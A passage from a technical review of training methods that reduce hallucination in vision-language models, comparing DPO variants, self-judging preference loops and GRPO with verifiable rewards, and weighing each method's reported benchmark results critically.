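### Blocking the view of the image

*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) describes VIGIL, which runs the model twice on the same undamaged image and answer. The second run blocks attention from the text tokens to the visual tokens in every layer of the language model. The image is still in the input, but the model can't use it to predict the answer. The loss has the same form as mDPO's image term, with this blind run in place of the damaged image. The reference model also runs blind for that half of the comparison,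 so both models face the same conditions.

The researchers compared this with other ways of hiding the image. On adversarial POPE, the blind run gave an F1 of 86.9, compared with 85.9 for shuffling the image, 85.6 for blurring it and 84.7 for blacking it out. They suspect that a corrupted image looks so unlike normal input that the model learns from that difference.

VIGIL also weakens the image term for answers that already depend on the image. The term's weight is 1 − tanh(g), where g is the absolute difference between the answer's log-probability with and without the image. The weight is about 0.54 when g is 0.5 and less than 0.04 when g is 2. To create the bad answers, the researchers prompt the reference model to add plausible details that the image doesn't show.

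VIGIL's training set has 120,000 pairs, of which 45% concern hallucination and the rest cover general questions, text and charts, and mathematics. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the adversarial POPE score rose from 80.5 after supervised fine-tuning to 82.8 with DPO and 86.9 with VIGIL. In the ablation, removing the blind comparison lowered the random POPE score by 3.2 points, more than removing the new bad answers (2.0) or the adjustable weight (1.1). The main results show a gain over DPO of 2.3 points on random POPE. Another table gives 5.7, but it seems to use DPO's adversarial score by mistake.

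Xiao and colleagues did more than most to check whether the model uses the image. On questions where the image matters a lot, the average log-probability gap between the normal and blind runs was 2.1 after DPO and 7.2 after VIGIL. The larger gap isn't strong evidence, because VIGIL trains the model to widen it, and a model can do that by getting worse when blind. It is also unclear how the image term pushed the gap so far beyond 2, since the term has almost no weight there.

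Two other results are more persuasive. On POPE's random split, VIGIL beat DPO by only 0.7 points on questions that depend little on the image, but by 9.3 points on those that depend on it most. VIGIL also raised accuracy on a test of locating described objects from 45.2% before preference training to 49.5%, although it never trains on locations. Accuracy after DPO was 44.8%.

### The comparison with GRPO

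VIGIL is a form of DPO. To compare it with reinforcement learning, Xiao and colleagues trained a baseline with GRPO, using POPE accuracy as the reward. MathVista, in the last column, tests mathematical reasoning about images.

| Training (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Adversarial POPE | MMHal-Bench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80.5 | 34.5 | 48.2 |
| DPO | 82.8 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO rewarded on POPE | 84.1 | 37.5 | 50.1 |
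| VIGIL | 86.9 | 40.2 | 49.5 |

The researchers conclude that enforcing dependence on the image works better than rewarding correct answers. But the GRPO baseline beat ordinary DPO on all three tests, which they don't discuss. The table suggests that GRPO was the better starting point and that VIGIL's additions more than made up the difference.

Training with a POPE reward wasn't a fair test of GRPO in general. The reward doesn't encourage accurate colours, correct counts or faithful descriptions, so there was little reason to expect much improvement on MMHal-Bench. VIGIL, by contrast, was trained on 120,000 varied pairs with deliberately constructed bad answers.

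The setup favoured GRPO in one respect, because it trained on the kind of question used in POPE. It still scored 2.8 points lower on POPE, perhaps because correctness is a poor signal, or because the run was too short or badly tuned. The paper doesn't give the number of training questions, the number of answers sampled for each or the length of the run. It also doesn't state whether the training questions were separate from the test questions.

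The comparison also changes both the algorithm and the feedback, so it shows that this yes-or-no reward is a weak substitute for VIGIL, but it doesn't show that GRPO itself is. To separate the two, the researchers would need a GRPO run whose reward also compares answers with and without the image, which they decided against because it would require many more forward passes.

### Corrections the model would almost never write

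A model can look closely at the image during preference training and still not learn to write the corrected answer. The formula for the best policy shows why. For two answers a and b to the same question, Z cancels and leaves:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose a is a correction that the reference model is a billion times less likely to write than b, its own hallucinated answer. The two become equally likely when the exponential equals a billion, which means a's reward must exceed b's by about 20.7β, because the natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7. With β at 0.1, that is 2.07 points, which under DPO's logistic formula means that people would choose the correction 89% of the time. If they chose it only 75% of the time, the best policy would still be about 17,000 times less likely to write the correction than the hallucination.

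A factor of a billion is easy to reach because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so nine tokens that are each ten times less likely are enough. A correction that changes "on" to "under" may be much closer to the model's own writing than a description that GPT-4V wrote from scratch. The problem should therefore be worse for rewritten answers than for small edits like those in RLHF-V.

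Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make a stronger version of this argument in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. They point out that the drift penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model, and conclude that DPO can never teach such an answer. In practice, language models give every answer some probability, however small, so learning these answers is difficult rather than impossible.

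Yang and colleagues add that DPO's updates on these answers weaken too early, because its loss depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how likely the answer has become. Suppose training raises the correction's log-probability by 10 and leaves the hallucination's unchanged. The correction is now 22,000 times more likely than before but still about 45,000 times less likely than the hallucination. Meanwhile, the strength of the update has fallen from 0.50 to 0.27, which is a substantial slowdown but not the near-total stop they describe.

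### Bringing the corrections within reach

Yang and colleagues' method, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), changes the model before preference training so that the corrections are no longer rare:

1. The model answers questions about a set of images.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer. It rates every sentence for hallucination and rewrites the false ones with as few changes as possible.
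3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model both the corrected answers and the reference answers. The result becomes the new reference model.
4. Preference training starts from this model and prefers the corrected and reference answers to the original ones. It also uses mDPO's anchor and image terms, with 30% of the pixels masked in the worse image.

Here "on-policy" has a looser meaning than usual. After the third step, the model assigns the corrections a reasonable probability, but they aren't sampled from it.

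The whole procedure uses only 4,800 samples. Because the researchers also tested the fine-tuning and the preference training separately, their results on AMBER's free descriptions show what each contributes:

| Training | 7B: descriptions with a false object | 7B: coverage | 13B: descriptions with a false object | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
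| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

Fine-tuning the model before preference training halves the hallucination rate compared with preference training alone. At seven billion parameters, coverage is the same with or without this fine-tuning, so the rate doesn't fall because the model mentions fewer objects. Fine-tuning alone also works surprisingly well, reducing the number of descriptions that contain hallucinations by about a third and slightly raising coverage, which preference training lowers.

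The researchers also checked the mechanism on 200 heavily revised answers. Preference training alone barely changed the probability of the corrections, while the full method raised it considerably. Most of the change came from the fine-tuning. The average drift from the original model was 0.28 per token after fine-tuning and 0.37 after the full method, compared with 0.04 after preference training alone. But the fine-tuning started with a learning rate 20 times that of preference training, so the drift penalty may not be the only reason preference training changed the model so little.

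These results fit the on-policy argument without proving it. The full method gives the model extra training on good answers, which might help even if those answers didn't match the preference pairs. A useful control would fine-tune the model on equally good answers to other questions, then train it on the same pairs.

The paper's abstract reports an "additional reduction" of 13.26% on AMBER over the previous best method, RLAIF-V, which trains on the model's own answers. The actual difference is 4.6 percentage points (11.6% against 16.2%), and the abstract's figure is that difference divided by the untrained model's rate. RLAIF-V also had higher coverage, at 50.4%, and a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, at 38% against 45%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models are more cautious and leave out some ambiguous details. On adversarial POPE, the smaller model's precision rose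 from 89.1% to 95.6%, but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered "yes" less often.

### Feedback on the steps before the answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (July 2026) observe in *Groc-PO* that a wrong final answer often follows from an earlier misreading of the image. They therefore give the model three questions about each image, with a preference pair for each question. The first asks the model to list objects and their attributes. The second, which uses pairs from RLHF-V, asks it to describe the image or answer a question about it, and the third requires reasoning. The prompt for each later question includes the correct answers to the earlier ones. The loss gives more weight to later questions and to pairs whose two answers are hard for the model to tell apart.

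This gives the model direct feedback on its list of objects, but it may make later steps depend less on the image. If the prompt already correctly lists what is in the kitchen, the model can reason from that list and ignore the photograph.

Training on 17,199 preference pairs from 5,733 images lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 61.4% to 47.0%. Zheng and colleagues credit the accumulated context, because the rate was 61.0% when they trained on the same pairs without it. That comparison put the version without context at a disadvantage, since many of the third questions make little sense without the earlier answers. They also trained with the context but the ordinary DPO loss, and the rate was 60.0%. If the version without context used the ordinary loss too, as its name ("Flattened DPO") suggests, adding the context lowered the rate by only one point, and switching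 to the weighted loss lowered it by another 13.

The results are also sensitive to the weighting. Doubling the setting that favours later questions, from 0.25 to 0.5, raised the rate from 47.0% to 55.5%. Such a large change on such a small test suggests that the best setting may have done well partly by chance. With the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell from 40% to 32%, a difference of about eight questions.

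### What remains at similar coverage

All five papers compare methods on the same base model, but their main results don't include answer length. The closest substitute is AMBER's coverage score, which only mDPO and OPA-DPO report. This table compares otherwise similar preference training with and without an image term. In the mDPO rows, adding the image term also meant adding the anchor.

| Method | Base model | Descriptions with a false object | Coverage |
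|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.5% → 24.5% | 55.1% → 52.4% |
| mDPO | Bunny-3B | 58.9% → 37.7% | 74.1% → 67.4% |
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.4% → 11.6% | 50.7% → 47.9% |
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 16.9% → 12.8% | 53.1% → 48.3% |

Coverage fell every time, so part of the benefit probably comes from mentioning fewer objects. The mDPO result on LLaVA-1.5-7B is the most convincing. The untrained model hallucinated in 34.7% of its descriptions and had 51.8% coverage, and mDPO cut that hallucination rate by nearly a third without reducing coverage. On Bunny, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated also fell, from 7.9% to 4.9%, so shorter descriptions are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

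The OPA-DPO rows are harder to interpret. About one description in six got stuck repeating itself without the image term, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when the term was included. The term clearly made training more stable, but this doesn't show that it made the model use the image more. The evidence for a gain from OPA-DPO's fine-tuning step is stronger, at least for the smaller model, because the hallucination rate halved at equal coverage.

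VIGIL's gains on POPE reflect better recognition of which objects are present. Answer length can't explain them, because every answer is "yes" or "no". For descriptions, VIGIL and Groc-PO both report results without coverage. Groc-PO's hallucination rate on AMBER is 25.2%, only slightly below the 27.3% that Zheng and colleagues report for DPO, and a small loss of coverage could explain the difference. Re-Align's gains on POPE with the 7-billion-parameter model are too small to mean much, given the benchmark's labelling errors.

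Wang and colleagues removed the images during training, but none of the five papers reports in its main results how accurately the trained models answer benchmark questions without images. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from reading the image better and how much from learning which objects are risky to mention.

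## Replacing human labels with AI feedback over repeated rounds

To build a preference pair, a person or a model must judge which answer is more faithful to the image. People are slow, commercial models cost money to use, and the pairs go out of date as the model being trained changes. Since 2024, researchers have tried using open models as judges, including the model being trained, and repeating the process with new answers.

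One round usually has four steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt about an image.
2. A judge scores the answers for hallucination.
3. A program turns the scores into preference pairs.
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round.

Each round needs fresh answers because the old pairs contain only mistakes made by earlier versions of the model, and the current version no longer makes some of them.

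Extra rounds have another effect that has nothing to do with fresh answers. Some loops replace the reference model with the updated model after each round, so the drift penalty starts again from zero. By the formula for the best policy, T rounds with the same reward would give:

π_T(y | I, x) ∝ π₀(y | I, x) · exp(T · r(I, x, y) / β)

If training were perfect, three rounds with β at 0.3 would produce the same policy as one round with β at 0.1. An improvement over several rounds could therefore come partly from a weaker drift penalty. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the repeated rounds with a single run at a lower β.

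### Checking one claim at a time

Tianyu Yu led the work on RLHF-V, which used human annotators. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced them with an open model. The team sampled several answers to the same prompt with the same settings, changing only the random seed, so the answers had similar styles and differed mainly in content.

A small language model then split each answer into claims, leaving out opinions, and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question. "A red kettle sits on the stove beside a microwave" might become "Is the kettle red?", "Is the kettle on the stove?" and "Is there a microwave beside the kettle?" The judge, a vision-language model, received the image and one question at a time. If it gave "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim was rejected.

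Each answer started at zero and lost one point for every rejected claim. Any two answers with different scores could form a pair, and the researchers kept at most two pairs per prompt. Because this scoring favours answers that make fewer claims, they also dropped pairs whose better answer was too short, until the average difference in length between the better and worse answers was less than one word.

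Scoring answers by the share of rejected claims worked less well than scoring them by the number. People found hallucinations in 53.4% of the answers from the model trained with the share, compared with 41.8% with the number. Adding several safe statements to an answer lowers its share of rejected claims, even if it still mentions a microwave that isn't in the image.

The full procedure had four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. For a seven-billion-parameter model, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, while the training took only six. Yu and colleagues tested two combinations of model and judge. The table gives the share of answers with a hallucination before and after training:

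| Model | Judge | Object HalBench | MHumanEval (marked by people) | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 54.5% → 10.5% | 67.1% → 44.5% | 63.5% → 32.3% |
| OmniLMM-12B | OmniLMM-12B | 19.4% → 4.5% | 52.7% → 35.6% | 36.5% → 32.3% |

As with RLHF-V, the reduction was much larger for errors about COCO objects than for errors overall. The main results cover only the finished models, so they don't show how much each of the four rounds added.

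### A model as its own judge

The OmniLMM result is more surprising because its training used no stronger vision-language model. Errors marked by people fell by about a third, nearly the same relative reduction as for LLaVA-1.5 with a much larger judge. The trained model also had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4V on MHumanEval (35.6% against 45.9%), but a higher one on MMHal-Bench (32.3% against 28.1%).

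OmniLMM was its own judge only in a limited sense. The judge was a version of the model from before preference training, so it didn't change as the policy improved, and it made only the visual judgements. A separate language model, which Yu and colleagues had trained on examples from the larger Llama 3 70B, split the answers and wrote the questions.

After training, the model could also rank its own answers, using the reward that DPO derives from the policy and the reference model. Yu and colleagues averaged this reward over the tokens of each answer because the sum tended to favour short answers. Choosing the best of 16 answers this way lowered the hallucination rate on MHumanEval to 29.5%.

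Evidence is mixed on whether the preference pairs have to come from the model being trained. With prompts from the RLHF-V dataset, training LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of its own answers reduced its hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 10.1%. When human-written answers replaced the better answers in those pairs, the rate was 25.7%, even though the human answers were more accurate. But OmniLMM's first-round pairs also reduced hallucination in four other models, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself.

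### Scoring sentences by their similarity to the image

An earlier form of self-judging uses the probability a model gives its own sentences. On its own, this rewards the model for whatever it was already inclined to write. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, added a second score from CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text. For each sentence s, the reward in Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) is:

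R(s) = λ · R_I(s) + (1 − λ) · R_T(s)

R_I is CLIP's measure of how similar the sentence is to the image, and R_T is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. The model writes several candidates for each sentence, and the search continues from those with the highest and lowest rewards. The finished answer with the highest total reward becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer.

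The best results came with λ at 0.9, which gives most of the weight to CLIP. At that setting, 21.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions contained a false object after three rounds. With λ at 0.1, the figure was 40.8%. CSR therefore depends on an outside model to score responses, although that model takes little compute to run.

Zhou and colleagues are unusual in reporting every round. They used the same 13,000 or so images and prompts each time, with new answers:

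| Round | 7B: captions with a false object | 7B: average length | 13B: captions with a false object | 13B: average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 89.0 | 48.3% | 89.7 |
| 1 | 26.6% | 80.6 | 36.0% | 98.9 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 82.6 | 36.0% | 105.0 |
| 3 | 21.0% | 83.3 | 28.0% | 107.8 |
| 4 | 19.0% | 81.3 | 27.4% | 112.3 |
| 5 | 18.3% | 82.1 | 28.0% | 102.4 |

The first round produced almost three quarters of the smaller model's total improvement. The larger model gained nothing in the second round, another eight percentage points in the third and almost nothing afterwards. The test has 500 images, so changes of one or two points may be due to chance.

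The smaller model's captions became about 8% shorter, nearly all of it in the first round, so brevity can't explain the later gains. The larger model hallucinated less while writing more. Its extra length may come from the reward, which adds up the sentence scores. No sentence can score below zero, so adding one never lowers the total. The results don't include coverage, so it is unclear whether the longer captions covered more of the image.

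With a different model, Vila-7B, three rounds lowered the share of captions with a false object only from 31.0% to 28.0%. The share of object mentions that were false was lowest after the first round, at 7.9%, and then rose to 8.2%.

### Adding hallucinations on purpose

Iterative training can also work without a judge. APASI, introduced by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, relies on the assumption that adding false statements to an answer makes it worse. It therefore treats the model's original answer as preferred and a copy with false statements added as rejected.

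To make the damage realistic, a program counts which objects appear together in the model's own descriptions. If a kitchen description mentions a refrigerator and a stove but no microwave, the program might pick "microwave". The model then completes a phrase such as "There is a microwave" without seeing the image. The completed sentence replaces one of the original sentences. Later sentences are more likely to be replaced because hallucinations tend to appear late.

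In one round of training, this procedure reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions with a false object from 51.0% to 38.1%. Using random absent objects instead of likely ones reduced the share only to 44.4%. When the model wrote the replacement sentences without being given an object, the share rose to 66.7%, higher than before training. Some of those sentences were probably true, so the training would have discouraged correct statements.

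The full loop has three rounds, which replace 60%, then 40%, then 20% of the sentences so that the two answers become harder to tell apart. It reduced the share to 31.7%. In a separate test, one round with 60% replacement, the same setting as the loop's first round, gave 46.4%. The second and third rounds together therefore probably contributed about 15 points, far more than the first.

But adding data helped more than adding rounds. Lu and colleagues ran a single round with 130,000 images instead of 23,000, and the share fell to 23.2%. APASI didn't improve simple recognition. The score on POPE's yes-or-no questions fell slightly, from 85.9 to 85.0, after either the three rounds or the larger single round.

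### Agreement between long and short answers

In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) noticed that LLaVA-1.5 described a potted plant that wasn't in the picture, then answered "no" when asked whether there was one. Their method uses such contradictions as the training signal. The model writes three answers to each prompt, then answers short questions about what it wrote. The answer with fewer "no" replies becomes the preferred one.

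This resembles RLAIF-V, except that the same model always does the checking and there is only one round. For image descriptions, the checking questions cover only whether objects are present. For other prompts, GPT-4 extracts claims about attributes and relations but doesn't judge them, so the procedure still relies partly on an outside model.

On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a false object fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, while coverage fell only from 51.4% to 50.2%. Han and colleagues also tried requiring the preferred answer to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one. With this requirement, coverage rose to 57.8%, but 25.9% of descriptions contained a false object. Both figures are better than the original model's, so this version may suit users who want fuller descriptions.

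All four methods have results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER's measure of how many object mentions are false. Lu and colleagues measured the first four trained models in this table, and Han and colleagues measured the last one:

| Method | Feedback | Rounds | False object mentions | Average reduction per round (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 7.8% | – |
| RLAIF-V | Larger model checks claims | 4 | 2.8% | 1.3 |
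| CSR | CLIP similarity and own probability | 3 | 4.4% | 1.1 |
| APASI | Added hallucinations | 3 | 5.7% | 0.7 |
| APASI, more images | Added hallucinations | 1 | 3.5% | 4.3 |
| Short-answer agreement | Model checks its own claims | 1 | 2.0% | 5.8 |

CSR's results show that the averages understate what a first round can do. The best result came from a single round with about 47,000 pairs. The methods differ in both the amount of data and the number of rounds, so the table doesn't show which matters more, but it gives little reason to think that repetition is essential.

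### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A model that judges its own outputs may miss the same kinds of errors it makes when generating them, a problem LLaVA-RLHF's first reward model also had. Training would then reinforce those errors, or at least fail to correct them.

The usual argument for AI feedback is that checking one claim is easier than writing a whole description. Many hallucinations come from the habits of long-form writing, and a short question removes most of the text that encourages them. A probing study of LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL also found that when a model answered wrongly, it usually contained evidence for the right answer, which suggests that a model can often do better than its first attempt.

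Yu and colleagues had the same AI model judge answers in two ways, claim by claim and with a single score for each whole answer. People agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs from claim-by-claim judging, but with only 66.7% of those from whole-answer scores. Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 54.5% on Object HalBench. Training on the claim-by-claim pairs lowered it to 20.6%, while training on the whole-answer pairs lowered it only to 53.1%.

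These agreement figures are somewhat generous, because any choice between two equally good answers counted as agreement. The samples may also have been small, since both percentages are multiples of one thirtieth. The difference in training results is more convincing.

Zhou and colleagues got a better result from judging whole answers. When LLaVA-1.5-7B compared its own answers in pairs and chose between them, the share of COCO captions with a false object fell from 48.8% to 24.0%, close to CSR's 21.0%. The two studies used different judges and tests, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

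Han and colleagues checked the judge's replies by hand, using 100 short questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their results give the share of "no" and "yes" replies that were right, but not the share of hallucinations that the judge caught. The last column below estimates that share on the assumption that the judge rejects 10% of claims:

| Type of claim | "No" replies that were right | "Yes" replies that were right | False claims caught (estimate) |
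|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 94% | 97% | 78% |
| Attribute | 80% | 82% | 33% |
| Relation | 77% | 74% | 25% |

For example, out of 100 claims about relations, the judge would correctly reject about 8 and wrongly approve about 23. These rough estimates suggest that the objection is mostly wrong about objects and mostly right about attributes and relations.

Other results fit this pattern. When Han and colleagues also scored the descriptions' claims about attributes and relations, the hallucination rate on AMBER rose from 12.5% to 15.2%. Their final model's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions about relations fell from 73.9% before training to 64.5% after. The trained model answered "no" much more often, which helps on AMBER's questions about whether objects exist because the correct answer to those is always "no".

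The trained model still struggled to count and to read text. One photograph showed a parking meter that charged $4 an hour. The untrained model answered $4.20, while the trained model answered $7.23 and added that the meter's instructions gave this price. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the model still cannot detect a large share of hallucinations.

A stronger judge also helps, even when judging single claims. When Yu and colleagues replaced the 34-billion-parameter judge with OmniLMM-12B, agreement with human judgments fell from 96.7% to 90.0%, and LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench after training was 33.0% instead of 20.6%.

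The CLIP model that CSR uses to score answers isn't fully independent of LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP image encoder. A detail that the encoder discards may be missing from both the answer and its score. APASI doesn't judge claims, so it can't approve a false one, but it also can't find errors in the preferred answers. It may also add an object to the rejected answer that is in the image but that the model didn't mention, and training would then discourage a true statement.

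Sampling also limits which errors this method can remove. If every sampled answer to a prompt mentions a microwave that isn't in the image, no pair contrasts an answer that has the error with one that doesn't, so even a perfect judge can't help. Errors that appear in nearly every sample are therefore the hardest to remove.

### Why later rounds add less

An AI judge's rejections can become less reliable as the model makes fewer false claims, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of false claims and 2% of true ones. If 20 of every 100 claims are false, it correctly rejects 16 and wrongly rejects about 1.6, so about 91% of its rejections are right. Once training has reduced the false claims to three in 100, it correctly rejects 2.4 and wrongly rejects about 1.9, so only about 55% are right. The preference pairs then increasingly train the model to avoid true statements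 that the judge tends to reject.

None of these papers measures the judge's accuracy round by round, but Lu and colleagues make a similar argument against fixed outside judges, which they expect to miss the remaining minor hallucinations once the policy is about as capable as the judge. The same argument would apply to OmniLMM's frozen copy of itself.

In CSR, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers narrowed from 0.033 in the first round to 0.025 in the second and stayed near that level. Zhou and colleagues think that these harder pairs strengthen the learning. But the narrower gap could equally mean that noise in the reward determined which answer was preferred in more of the pairs, which would help explain why the gains shrank.

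Better base models may start closer to this limit. Han and colleagues' method cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER by more than two thirds, but it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's only from 26.6% to 25.2%. But with the slightly older Qwen2-VL-7B, one round of APASI reduced the share of COCO captions with a false object from 44.4% to 23.8%.

In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a consensus check to find hallucinations in a model's answer, then have the model correct it, so the original and corrected answers in each pair are both in the model's own words. They report better results than earlier methods with only 5,200 samples.

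*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) describes other work that drops the pairs and uses the model's own confidence, or its checks of its own solutions, as the reward in reinforcement learning. Confidence is a risky reward for reducing hallucination because a model may have high confidence in a wrong answer, such as calling a red kettle blue.

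## Rewarding correct final answers

When a question has a known answer, a program can score the model's response without a judge. It gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't, which is called a verifiable reward. DeepSeek-R1, a text model, learned to solve hard problems from such rewards, and developers have since applied the method to vision-language models, mostly using math problems with diagrams.

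Before answering, these models write a reasoning chain that describes the image and works through the problem. The program does not check the chain, so a false description does not lower the reward if the final answer is right.

### How GRPO scores an answer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for this training, samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

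A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the reward for one answer, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A is the answer's advantage. Suppose the question about the kitchen photograph is how many more chairs the table needs to seat five people. There are two chairs, so the answer is three. Five sampled answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82.

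One of the correct answers might count the two chairs and subtract. The other might describe a chair and a stool beside a microwave and also arrive at three. The kitchen has no stool or microwave, but this answer gets the same advantage of +1.22. A third answer might count the chairs correctly and then subtract wrongly. Its accurate description would still get −0.82, because every token in an answer has the same advantage.

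The policy then maximises the average of this expression over the group, minus the usual drift penalty:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If ε is 0.2, raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. PPO limits its updates in the same way, but GRPO replaces PPO's value model with the group's average reward.

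Rare successes get the largest advantages. If only one of the five answers is correct, its advantage is +2.0 and the others get −0.5, so a lucky guess on a question the model usually gets wrong strongly affects training. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training. Developers often give half the reward for following a required layout, but once all the answers follow it, that half no longer affects the advantages.

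### Training with the wrong pictures

Rewarding correct answers teaches a model to read images only if reading them helps it earn the reward. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested how much the training images matter. They used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the 2,100 training problems in Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams, and sampled five answers per problem.

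One run used the normal data. In the others, the researchers replaced every diagram with a blank image, replaced it with a random image from the dataset, or removed the question and its stated conditions from the text. They then tested all the models on four mathematics benchmarks with the images and text intact. These are the average scores:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | 50.89 |
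| Normal data | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Question text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

The smaller model gained only about half as much from each kind of damaged data as from real images. The larger model gained almost as much from blank images as from real ones, and slightly more from random images.

The 0.71-point lead of random images over real ones is weak evidence that random images are better. The lead is small and comes mostly from one benchmark, and real images did slightly better on two of the other three. The finding that blank images are nearly as good as real ones for the larger model is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues repeated it with two other training sets. When trained on a mixture of 7,000 mathematics problems, the larger model averaged 55.31 with real images and 54.79 with blank ones. When trained on CLEVR,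 which asks about pictures of simple coloured shapes, it averaged 51.93 with real images and 52.37 with blank ones. The smaller model did better with real images on all three training sets, by 1.0 to 2.5 points.

A model can learn some geometry from blank diagrams. Before training, the 7B model answered 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems correctly without the diagram, partly by luck and partly because the text gives some of the information. GRPO makes these correct answers more likely. Some of them contain sound reasoning about an invented figure, which the model can learn. After training, its accuracy with blank images was 14.1%.

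The researchers think the training mainly strengthens the language model's existing reasoning ability. In support of this, they found that models trained on blank images were no better at answering questions with blank images than normally trained models, so training on blank images probably hadn't just taught them to guess what was missing.

### Using the image and learning from it

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that this kind of training makes models rely more on text. Their own test points the other way, though only slightly. They replaced the images in the four benchmarks with blank ones and measured how far the average score fell:

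| Model | Training | Real test images | Blank test images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 39.72 | 23.82 | 15.90 |
| 3B | Normal data | 44.74 | 26.12 | 18.62 |
| 3B | Blank images | 42.25 | 25.45 | 16.80 |
| 7B | None | 50.89 | 29.20 | 21.69 |
| 7B | Normal data | 53.52 | 30.68 | 22.84 |
| 7B | Blank images | 53.15 | 31.54 | 21.61 |

Removing the images lowered the models' scores more after normal training than before it, which suggests that the training had not made them ignore images. The 7B model gained 2.63 points from training, of which 1.48 remained without images. The 3B model lost slightly over half of its gain without images.

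The results by question type on one benchmark fit the researchers' conclusion better. Normal training raised the 7B model's accuracy by about 5 points on questions that state most of the information in the text, and by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the three types that depend more on the diagram.

The tasks also limit what we can learn about hallucination from the study. Nearly all of them are mathematical. A geometry problem often states lengths and angles in words, whereas a request to describe a photograph gives the model no such help. The scores measure accuracy, so they don't count false statements about the image.

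Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at 17.5% accuracy on new problems, and GRPO on Geometry3K raised this by 23.8 percentage points with real images and by 12.5 points with plain grey canvases. With the 7B model, the grey canvases gave 78% of the gain from real images (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%). Better formatting alone doesn't explain these gains, because training on grey canvases still produced about half the gain of training on real images on questions where the untrained 3B model already gave a readable answer.

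When the researchers removed the test images, however, none of the 3B models scored more than five points above the untrained model. Even the model trained on grey canvases needed test images to benefit from its training, although it had seen no images while training. Comparing accuracy with and without test images can therefore show that a model uses images, but showing that training taught the model to read them requires a second training run without images.

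Ye and colleagues also tested which visual skills had changed. They made pairs of images that shared a question but differed in one visual fact, so a model had to answer each image differently to get the pair right. After training on Geometry3K, the 3B model was 14.3 points better at reading a marked value, but training on grey canvases gave almost the same gain (13.8 points). The model's ability to find a named point in a plot and read its coordinates barely changed.

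Longer training made the model worse at finding named points, even as its benchmark accuracy improved. In two runs of 400 steps, which also updated the image encoder, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

The errors were consistent across runs. Three models trained separately on grey canvases each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved. All three answered wrongly on 40 images, and on 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer. At least one of the models trained on real images made the same mistake on 29 of the 39. Training on correct answers seems to have strengthened particular default answers, whether or not the model could see the images. The 7B model, by contrast, became 3.5 points better at finding named points in a shorter run with real images.

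### When guessing can't earn the reward

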